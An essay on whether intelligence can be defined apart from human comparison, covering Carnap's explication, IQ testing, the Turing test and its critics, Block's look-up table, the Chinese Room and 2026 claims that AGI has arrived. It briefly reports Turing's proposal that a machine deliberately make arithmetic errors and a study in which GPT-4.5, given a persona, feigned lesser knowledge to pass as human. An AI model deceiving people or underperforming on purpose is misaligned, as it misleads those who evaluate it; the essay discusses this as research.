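# Defining intelligence apart from human comparison, and whether intelligence implies purpose or choice

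## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. People learn the word from human cases, such as a quick pupil or a good chess player, and then extend it to crows, octopuses and computers. No definition satisfies all the specialists. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 that experts had proposed, and according to an essay in Notes from the Circus, no two of them quite agreed.

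That matters less when only humans are being compared. It matters more now that there are language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People argue about whether these systems are intelligent and how close they are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for AI with broad ability that different authors define differently. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain that the criteria for AGI keep getting stricter as AI systems master tasks that people thought needed a human intellect.

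A definition of intelligence drawn from humans may end up describing humans rather than intelligence. Humans seem a natural fixed standard because they are, in the words of Hendrycks and colleagues, "the only existing example of general intelligence". But humans get tired and forget telephone numbers as well as reason and plan, and a single example doesn't show which of these features count. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that a definition with humanity as its only target cannot claim to be general.

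A definition that leaves humans out can lose the ordinary meaning of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining it as the time it takes to run 100 metres. That definition would be precise and would apply to robots as well as people, but running speed is not what anyone means by intelligence.

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of AI research, asks whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not depend on relating it to human intelligence, and answers, "Not yet." He explains that researchers understand some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others, so they cannot say in general which kinds of computation count as intelligent.

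### Measuring by ranking

Psychologists had meanwhile found a way to measure something they called intelligence without first agreeing on what it was. Their tests first came into wide use during the First World War, on US Army recruits. History Matters, a site for history teachers, describes the public dispute that followed.

One critic, the journalist Walter Lippmann, describes in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) how a tester works. The tester invents puzzles that seem to call for memory, ingenuity and so on, tries them on a mixed group of children, and keeps the ones that separate the ages. A puzzle that 60 percent of twelve-year-olds but only 20 percent of eleven-year-olds can solve becomes a puzzle for age twelve. One item required children to define three words out of pity, revenge, charity, envy and justice. "To be sorry for some one" passed as a definition of pity, but "mercy" failed.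 Lippmann objects that the children's results determine which puzzles are kept, and that nothing outside this procedure shows that the puzzles test intelligence.

A year later the psychologist Edwin Boring more or less accepted the description but drew a different conclusion. Boring noted in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that people who take an intelligence test twice get about the same score, and that people who take two different tests come out in about the same order, so there is something stable to study. Boring argued that "Intelligence is what the tests test," meaning that measurable intelligence has to be defined, at the start, as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test.

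Psychology students now learn this remark as an example of a silly definition. Boring was more careful than that. The article calls the definition narrow, regrets that psychologists had not chosen a more technical word, and offers the definition only as a point of departure, to hold until further observation allows someone to extend it. (Boring also believed that a common factor runs through the different tests, which is a separate claim.)

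The remark still has defenders, including Han van der Maas and two colleagues in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014). They argue that an IQ score may be an index like the Dow Jones average, a convenient weighted sum with no single underlying quantity. On their view, the reason to choose one index over another is that it better predicts outcomes such as success at school and at work.

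A modern IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a human reference group, on a scale that sets the average at 100. When the test is given to something that isn't human, it is no longer obvious what the score means.

### Why the same test may measure something else in a machine

McCarthy gives the example of repeating a long string of digits. Children who can do this tend to do well on other intellectual tasks too, so digit span is a useful item on a children's test. But the task is trivial for even an extremely limited computer, so an examiner learns almost nothing from the computer's success about what else it can do.

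Boring had seen the same difficulty with the mazes and puzzle-boxes that experimenters of the time gave animals. He held that these do not count as intelligence tests until someone shows by observation that the results correlate with what human tests measure. The same requirement applies to machines.

Psychologists have a formal version of the demand, which they call measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set it out for language models. Suppose a person's score on item $i$ of a test is

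$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the hidden trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item reflects that trait, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The test is invariant for a group $g$ if

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level $y$ of the trait, $F$ being the distribution of scores. In words: once you know how much of the trait someone has, knowing which group they belong to tells you nothing more about how they will score. Digit span plausibly breaks this rule between children and computers, because $\lambda_i$ is sizeable for the children and close to zero for the machines. Where invariance fails, Sühr and colleagues argue, either the test is flawed or the trait is a different thing in the two groups. They compare the situation to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may well return a number,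 but if the number is zero nobody concludes that the robot has died.

There is evidence that this happens in practice. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, reports that Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 human questionnaires. Such questionnaires often include opposite items for the same trait, such as "I am talkative" and "I am usually quiet". People who agree with one kind of item tend to disagree with the other, and the correlations in the human samples ran from −0.69 to −0.82. Models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with its opposite, with correlations from +0.61 to +0.81. Response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the item, explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation among models, compared with 9 to 16 percent among people.

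This result does not show that ability tests fail in the same way, because ticking "agree" is different from solving a problem. A model that answers a hard reasoning question correctly has at least completed the task. But the questionnaires had worked on humans, and when given to models they produced tidy scores that measured something else.

### Carnap's way of replacing a concept

If the everyday concept is too vague and the tests are too closely tied to people, what would count as a good definition? The philosopher Rudolf Carnap answered questions of this type with a procedure he called explication, which he worked out most fully in a 1950 book on probability. Explication replaces a somewhat unclear and inexact concept (the explicandum) with a clearer and more exact one (the explicatum), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes it.

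Carnap's standard example is the word "fish". Its old everyday sense included whales, which live in the sea and look like fish. That sense is adequate for fishmongers, but zoologists needed a better one, and Carnap calls their replacement *piscis*. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) gives a simplified definition of *piscis* as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a similar example from 2006, when astronomers defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round under its own gravity and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight of the nine familiar planets met this definition, but Pluto did not and lost its status.

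The work has two steps. Someone first pins down informally which use of the old word is at issue, with examples and counterexamples, and then gives rules for the new concept. Carnap judges the result by four criteria:

- Similarity to the ordinary concept. People should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though Carnap permits considerable differences.
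- Exactness. The rules for using the new concept should be precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness. The new concept should support many general statements, such as laws or theorems.
- Simplicity. The concept should be as simple as the other three criteria allow. This one matters least and mostly serves to break ties.

All four requirements are matters of degree, and meeting one more fully can mean meeting another less fully. *Piscis* lost some similarity but was more fruitful, which made the change worthwhile. The 100-metre definition of intelligence loses nearly all similarity without any gain.

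Boring's definition meets these standards fairly well when applied only to people. It is exact, and it has been fruitful, since the scores correlate with many other things. It does less well on similarity to the ordinary concept. Chen points out that it excludes cats and dogs, infants, and anyone who cannot read or communicate well enough to take the test. Its fruitfulness is also in doubt for machines, because the correlations that made the scores useful come from human populations. A definition can also become less exact when it is extended from people to machines. Chen gives the example of "memory", which an engineer can add to a computer but not to a person.

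Explications are not true or false, because the old concept was inexact and had no exact boundary for the new one to match. Carnap thought the sensible question was whether a proposal is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. But once zoologists have settled on *piscis*, whether a whale is cold-blooded is a matter of fact that no convention can change. Two people who disagree about whether a language model is intelligent can save a lot of time by finding out whether they are using different definitions and agree on every fact about the model, or share a definition and disagree about what the model can do.

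The word "intelligence" could also easily turn out to cover more than one concept, as "probability" did. Carnap concluded that people had used "probability" both for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and for how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. Much of the earlier dispute about probability came from people answering different questions.

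The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap's method. To offer a scientific concept to someone puzzled by an ordinary one, he wrote, "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that they disappear or become answerable once someone states them exactly. Both seem right about some cases. A score on a newly stipulated measure will not satisfy someone who wonders whether a machine really thinks. Whoever proposes the measure should explain how it bears on that question, and Carnap's requirement that the new concept be similar to the old one provides only part of the explanation.

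### Three jobs for the human case

Definitions of intelligence can involve humans in three ways, and a lot of confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. Humans can be the example from which people learn the word. They can be the unit of measurement, as when someone rates a system by the share of people it outperforms. Or likeness to humans can be a requirement, so that nothing counts as intelligent unless it resembles a human in some particular way.

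A word can come from one kind of thing without that thing becoming the unit of measurement or a standard that other things must resemble. People learned what flying is by watching birds, but they measure an aircraft's speed in kilometres per hour and its height in metres. They also agree that an airliner flies, even though it has no feathers and could not pass for a bird.

The origin of a unit also doesn't limit what it can measure, as long as the quantity being measured is the same. Engineers can rate engines in horsepower because engines and horses both produce power. The foot is named after a part of the human body, but it measures the length of a brick as well as the height of a soldier. Lippmann objected that intelligence testers had not identified such a quantity.

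The analogy with flight is limited because people could easily agree on what counts as staying in the air, and engineers had a theory of air and lift that applied to every kind of wing. McCarthy's "not yet" implies that intelligence has no such theory. Flight shows that a definition independent of the original example is possible in principle, though we may still lack one for intelligence.

The classic descriptions of AI refer to humans without making clear whether the comparison supplies examples of intelligence or sets a requirement for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes two of them. McCarthy describes the aim as machines that behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human, and Marvin Minsky describes it as machines that do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Both can be read as using humans only as a source of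 examples. McCarthy also refuses to treat the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, as a requirement for intelligence, though it looks more like one than these descriptions do. He holds that a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but that one that fails might be intelligent and just not know enough about humans to imitate one.

Definitions of AGI vary in the same way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. A 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin describes AGI without mentioning humans, as systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in different contexts and learn to solve problems unknown when the systems were made.

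Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare AI systems with people across ten faculties taken from human psychology. They concede that some aspects of human cognition may not matter in artificial systems, and that such systems probably have cognitive processes that humans lack. A profile limited to the ten human faculties would not include those processes.

### Defining a thing and testing for it

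A definition of intelligence states what it is to be intelligent, whereas a test is a fallible way of finding out whether something is. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the two apart. They define an AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test for this in ten areas worth 10 percent each. In October 2025 they reported total scores of 27 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57 percent for its successor, GPT-5. Someone could accept the definition and think the tests badly chosen, or the other way round.

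Only a score of 100 percent on the tests counts as AGI, and one of the ten areas tested is auditory processing, which includes speech, rhythm and music. A system that cannot hear can therefore score at most 90 percent, however well it reasons. A well-educated deaf adult would also lose most of those ten points. The tests thus turn a comparison with humans into a requirement for AGI, though the one-sentence definition gives little sign of this.

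A test can overestimate or underestimate intelligence. Chen mentions that researchers have built AI specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and success there may not extend to other tasks. The answers may also have been in a model's training data. Conversely, a capable system can fail a test that demands something irrelevant, like passing for human. Boring's definition rules out both errors, because if intelligence is just what the tests test, a test cannot be wrong about it. His definition is tolerable as a starting point for studying one population, but much harder to accept when the question is whether the test suits a new kind of subject.

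The first question is whether anybody can define intelligence apart from humans, keeping them as the example but taking the unit and the criteria for what counts as intelligent from elsewhere. The second, whether intelligence implies a purpose or the power to choose, arises as soon as people try to answer the first. McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", mentions goals but not humans. Goertzel and Pennachin's description of AGI includes "autonomous self-control". Everyone learned the word "intelligent" from creatures that want things and make choices, so we need an argument to decide whether wanting and choosing are part of intelligence or only features of those first examples.

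## "True AI": behaving intelligently and being intelligent

People sometimes ask whether a system is "true AI", meaning that it is really intelligent and doesn't merely produce intelligent-looking results. The word "artificial" doesn't settle the question, because it can describe a real thing made by people, such as artificial light, or an imitation, such as artificial flowers. Someone who denies that a chatbot is true AI is saying that it only imitates intelligence.

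The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the phrase "true AI" in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). His examples are the thinking machines of science fiction, such as HAL 9000, and he excludes Siri and robot vacuum cleaners. He also treats "AGI" and "strong AI" as synonyms for it, though AGI concerns how many things a system can do and strong AI concerns whether a computer can have a mind. A dog presumably has some real intelligence despite its narrow range of abilities. It is harder to say whether a machine could have a very wide range of abilities and no real intelligence.

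### Turing's substitute question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game, which he describes as closely related to the first and much less ambiguous. He refuses to answer the original question by studying how people use the word "think", because that would leave the matter to an opinion poll. The substitution resembles Carnap's explication, which dates from the same year, though Turing offers a test rather than a definition.

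In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. Most later versions drop the man and woman and have a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

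Typing hides the machine's appearance and voice but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

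Turing saw the problem with a test of intelligence that penalizes good arithmetic. He notes that a person pretending to be a computer would do very badly, but this wouldn't show that people can't think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He calls this objection "a very strong one", but answers that it needn't trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Success therefore counts in a machine's favour, while failure proves little. McCarthy treated the test the same way.

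Turing defends his game as a test of thinking against an objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replies that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, yet we accept what he calls the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He adds that examiners already use a version of his game, the oral exam, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines asking a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its first line, and the machine answering that it wouldn't scan. He doubts that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up.

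Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

### GPT-4.5 in the imitation game

It took 75 years for researchers to report that a machine had passed a controlled version of the game with both a human and a machine witness. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with two witnesses at once, another participant and one of four AI systems. After up to five minutes, the interrogator said which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

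Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of its games when it was instructed to adopt a persona, more often than they picked the actual humans. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56 percent with the same instructions. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent of its games, so they were not just guessing.

The persona was a rather introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in under five words and doesn't claim wide knowledge. When the same GPT-4.5 was told only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36 percent of its games. That would still satisfy Turing's forecast, since interrogators were right only 64 percent of the time. The model had the same knowledge and problem-solving ability in both conditions. The persona prompt doubled its score by advising it on how to seem like a teenager,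 including by seeming less knowledgeable.

The interrogators' behaviour supports the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were mostly about style and conversational flow. One of the reasons most likely to accompany a correct verdict was that the witness *didn't* know something an AI would know. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness and measures intelligence only indirectly. They also point out that simple tricks can't fully explain the results, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person the interrogator was questioning at the same time. That seems right, and keeping up an appropriate conversation with a stranger does take some ability. But a difference in GPT-4.5's intelligence can't explain the gap between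 36 and 73 percent.

### A test that only seagulls pass

The cognitive scientist Robert French made this criticism decades before any machine passed. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone has seen are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that; staying up, because clouds and balloons do; and having wings and feathers, because penguins have them. They give up on a definition and agree on a test instead. They will watch a seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens, and will certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which.

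The test correctly excludes pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers accept this because failing the test proves nothing, and they only want to be certain about the machines that pass. French replies that they have a test for flight as a Nordic seagull practises it, and that Turing's game likewise tests for intelligence as humans practise it.

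French accepted that anything able to pass the test would be intelligent, but he thought the test was useless in practice because only something that had lived a human life could pass it. An interrogator could ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, and compare their ratings with those of people polled the day before. Most people find the first name awful and the second rather sweet because they unconsciously associate them with words like "ugly" and "cuddly". Other questions look more ordinary, such as how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he went further, saying that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a human could pass.

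French's prediction has not held up well. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2002) had already argued that a computer without a body could answer such questions, since it could learn many of people's associations from their writing without sharing their experiences. In 2025, GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of the test without a body or a human upbringing. That experiment did not try the much harder test French had in mind, with prepared questions and no time limit. Still, his claim about what the test is for does not depend on his prediction about who could pass. Even if a machine learned to fly exactly like a seagull, the radar test would still be a bad way to find out whether helicopters fly.

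### The look-up table

French and Turing both allow that passing the Turing test is enough for intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block denied even this in a 1981 paper built around an imaginary machine.

1. A typed conversation of limited length, say an hour, can only go in a finite number of ways. In principle, then, a team of people could list every one in which the machine's side of the conversation is sensible.
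2. A machine could store this list. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has, and prints the next line. Its replies would be sensible whatever the interrogator typed.
3. This machine is not intelligent. It only matches strings of letters, and the good sense in its replies is that of the people who made the list.
4. So a machine can behave just as an intelligent person would and not be intelligent. Behaviour isn't enough.

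In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends a view he calls psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent "depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it." The processing doesn't have to be human. Many kinds of process might qualify, but looking up finished answers does not.

Most people grant premise 2, since the machine is set up to make it true. An obvious worry is premise 1, because the list would be absurdly large. Suppose the interrogator types only 200 characters in total, on a keyboard with 30 keys. The table needs an entry for every possibility, including the gibberish, and that makes

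$$30^{200} \approx 10^{295}$$

entries. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody will ever build the thing.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, considers this reply in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He calls it true but beside the point, because Block's argument concerns what intelligence is, not what anyone could build. Maudlin is right about attempts to *define* intelligence as good conversational behaviour, because a definition must also hold in imaginary cases.

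Size matters a great deal, though, if behaviour is only *evidence* of intelligence. We can accept that a look-up table would be unintelligent and still know that nothing we actually talk to is one. If a system that fits in a data centre gives sensible replies to questions that are new to it, it must somehow be working out many of those replies from a much smaller store than a look-up table would need. This removes one reason for calling the process unintelligent, though it doesn't prove that the process is intelligent. Maudlin responds by citing language models as evidence that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point at issue.

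Other critics dispute the step from 3 to 4. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal workings. There is some reason to look more closely at the behaviour, since the table has no entry for the sixty-first minute and its makers could not have included news from after they wrote it. Block can answer that they should have written a longer table and guessed at the news, which is a fair reply in a thought experiment.

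The table is also a sort of recording. Turing mentions a machine that plays back someone reading a sonnet, and thought a sustained oral exam would expose it. Block's machine is a recording so long that no exam outlasts it. A recording of an intelligent conversation normally comes from some intelligence, even if the loudspeaker has none. The good replies are evidence that somebody or something did some thinking, so whether the machine itself is intelligent depends largely on when the thinking happened and who or what did it.

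### The Chinese Room, and Floridi on what is plausible

Block's argument leaves open the possibility that a computer with the right program would be intelligent. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no program could be enough. He accepted weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, but rejected strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands things.

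Searle argued against the second by imagining himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to choose which symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside take his replies for those of a native speaker, though he still doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running a program does nothing that he isn't doing in the room, so running a program can't be sufficient for understanding.

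The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and perhaps the whole system of man, rules and paper understands it. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then contain a second system, which could understand things he did not.

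Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a computer simulation of adding up a column of figures does add them up. Whether a computer could understand depends largely on whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic, and Searle's Chinese room thought experiment doesn't settle that. It persuades by having us imagine ourselves in the room, but a person shuffling slips of paper is a poor guide to whether a vast and fast process could understand. Even if Searle is right that the room understands nothing, it could still be intelligent under McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

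Floridi rejects both the enthusiasts and those who agree with Searle that computers can't think. He argued in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), and again in 2022, that true AI "is not logically impossible, but it is utterly implausible." The idea contains no contradiction, but neither does the idea that an unknown relative has died and left you $10 million, and a lack of contradiction is a very weak reason to expect anything. He thinks machines succeed at more and more tasks with no intelligence at all, as a dishwasher succeeds at washing dishes.

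His main reason is that nobody has any idea how to engineer true AI, partly because we understand so little about our own intelligence. The premise may well be correct, but I don't think the conclusion follows, because evolution produced intelligent animals without any understanding of intelligence. Turing wanted to allow for machines whose builders could not describe how they worked because their methods were "largely experimental", which is a good description of how companies train language models.

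Floridi also put some weight on the Turing test. In 2015 he promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program passed it in a well-known annual competition before July 2018. In 2022 he called the test a very low bar and remarked that no AI had ever got over it. He compared it to a driving test, where failing shows that you are not a safe driver but passing doesn't show that you are. Since he had said this in advance, the GPT-4.5 result doesn't refute him. It should still move him a little. Write $H$ for the hypothesis that machines of this type are intelligent. Then

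$$P(H) = P(H \mid \text{pass})\,P(\text{pass}) + P(H \mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})$$

so the probability beforehand is a weighted average of the two probabilities afterwards. If failure would lower it, success has to raise it. How far depends on how surprising the success was.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that what Floridi finds implausible had already happened. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do. (The lead author, Eddy Keming Chen, is not the Chen of the 100-metre example.) They admit that there is no sharp line, but say that it is enough to work with clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence,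 and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate.

They then reject some requirements they consider unreasonable. In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson lists perfection, mastery of every subject, resemblance to the human mind and superhuman ability. No person is perfect or masters everything, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine.

Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. We judge other people to be intelligent without looking inside their heads, because intelligence best explains what we observe when we talk to them and watch them solve problems. Chen and colleagues want language models to be judged the same way. They sort the evidence into levels, from ordinary conversation and basic literacy, through gold-medal results in olympiads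 and PhD-level problems in several fields, to revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence. They conclude that, by reasonable standards, some artificial systems now have general intelligence.

Several critics said the definition conflicts with the rest of the argument. Chen and colleagues dismiss the requirement of a body as anthropocentric, and point out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, finds this puzzling because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do. If the alien can't do some of those things, it may be intelligent, but it doesn't have AGI as they define it. Will Conner suspects that the same passage switches between "intelligence"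 and "general intelligence". *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the article, criticizes another switch, from general intelligence to AGI.

I think Story has found a real fault, but it is easy to fix. Chen and colleagues can use human tasks to measure machines without requiring machines to do the tasks as humans do, much as engineers rate engines in horsepower without requiring them to work like horses. But they can't present this measure as a definition of general intelligence. If they offered it as a *sufficient* condition, so that anything able to do nearly everything humans can do with their minds is generally intelligent, the alien would not be a problem. They would still need to explain which human abilities count as cognitive, and whether controlling a hand is one of them.

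Maudlin objects instead to the inference from behaving intelligently to being intelligent. When we conclude that a person is intelligent, he says, we rely not only on their behaviour but also on our knowledge that they are a human with a normal brain and no phone hidden under the desk. He compares this to recognising fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not once you learn that many people have been making things that look like fruit. Similarly, it is relevant evidence that engineers built a language model and that it never grew up or went to school. Considering that evidence is ordinary good reasoning, not a bias against machines.

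This is surely correct as a point about evidence. The origin matters if it supplies a rival explanation of the behaviour. Imitation fruit looks like fruit because someone wanted it to. Developers first train language models to predict what people write, so we should expect the models to sound like intelligent people whether or not they are intelligent. That makes fluent conversation much weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. The training does less to explain success on a problem whose answer nobody had ever written down. But another commenter asked Maudlin whether any level of performance could persuade him on its own, and he said no, because of the look-up table. I think he infers too much from the table. It shows that behaviour can't *guarantee* intelligence, but practically no evidence guarantees what it supports.

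The fullest reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing good scores with intelligence and of quietly weakening the meaning of "AGI". Earlier definitions, they say, required flexible competence that carries over to new situations, whereas companies train their systems on the tests or very similar material. Medical models, for example, can stay accurate when key information is missing but become unstable after minor changes to the questions.

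They also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable various news sources were. The two groups often reached the same verdicts but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

Two complaints here need different answers. The first is that the models perform worse than they seem to, because their performance breaks down outside the tests. This is a criticism of their behaviour, and better tests can settle it. In the news experiment, too, the difference showed up in behaviour when the researchers gave the models uncertain cases. The second complaint is that even the right outputs would prove little if the wrong sort of process produced them. To support it, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would need to say which processes are the right sort and why, since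 a difference from the human process is not by itself a defect.

Part of their reply soon became outdated. They played down reports that AI had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the systems mostly recombined known techniques quickly and some of the problems were open only because few people had tried them. In September 2026 a new OpenAI model helped to improve a result on gaps between prime numbers, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Later that autumn AI systems proved some famous open problems in mathematics, which had not stayed open through obscurity. The systems may still have recombined known techniques, but so do most human mathematicians, and nobody had combined them in the right way before, so the models could not have copied the answers. Searle could still say that these systems, like his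 room, produce correct answers without understanding them.

### When solved tasks stop counting

Once a machine can do something, people often decide that doing it never took intelligence, a habit often called the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that we redefine "real intelligence" each time so that it still separates humans from machines. Chess was seen as a test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it was considered less important. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, it attracted little attention.

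Some of this is plain goalpost-moving, in which people raise the standard only because a machine has met it. But a machine's success can also show that a test was poor. Before computers, it was reasonable to guess that anything able to beat a world chess champion could also think about other things. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 but couldn't do that. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned from the result that chess, like repeating digits, is a better test of people than of machines.

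One way to tell the two apart is to check when the objection was first made. French published his parable in 1990, and *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) argued that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI. No machine was close to passing then, so people who were unimpressed by GPT-4.5 for French's reasons had not changed their standard. It also helps to ask whether a new standard comes with an explanation of what was wrong with the old one, and whether ordinary people meet the new one.

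Gary Marcus, one of the critics of the *Nature* article, helped write the definition of AGI as matching a well-educated adult, and he has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage that includes ten tasks. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a way of making "well-educated adult" concrete. It includes learning a new video game within hours, which many adults can do, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any can. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of shifting the debate towards superintelligence. The screenplay does look too demanding as a test of what a well-educated adult can do, but the terms of the bet are written down, so everyone can see whether they change.

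People have repeatedly predicted that a task would require real intelligence, then withdrawn the prediction after a machine did the task. Even if each revision was sensible, we should be suspicious when they all go in the same direction. We may be bad at choosing tests, or intelligence may consist largely of abilities like these, each of which looks mechanical once we can see how a machine does it. Someone who thinks we are just bad at choosing tests should be able to name, in advance, a result that would change their mind.

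### "AGI has arrived"

People can also lower the standard for true AI, or drop it. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He left readers to decide whether they agreed. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which had supplied the chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

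Huang gave no definition, and Marcus objected that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". It is less clear whether Brockman gave one. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes to him a phrase of OpenAI's, systems that are generally smarter than humans. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes a different definition from the company's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI.

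The choice of definition makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues think models had met their definition by February. The charter's definition requires a comparison across most of the economy, which a single model's test scores can't provide. "Generally smarter than humans" requires an agreed way to compare how smart two very different things are.

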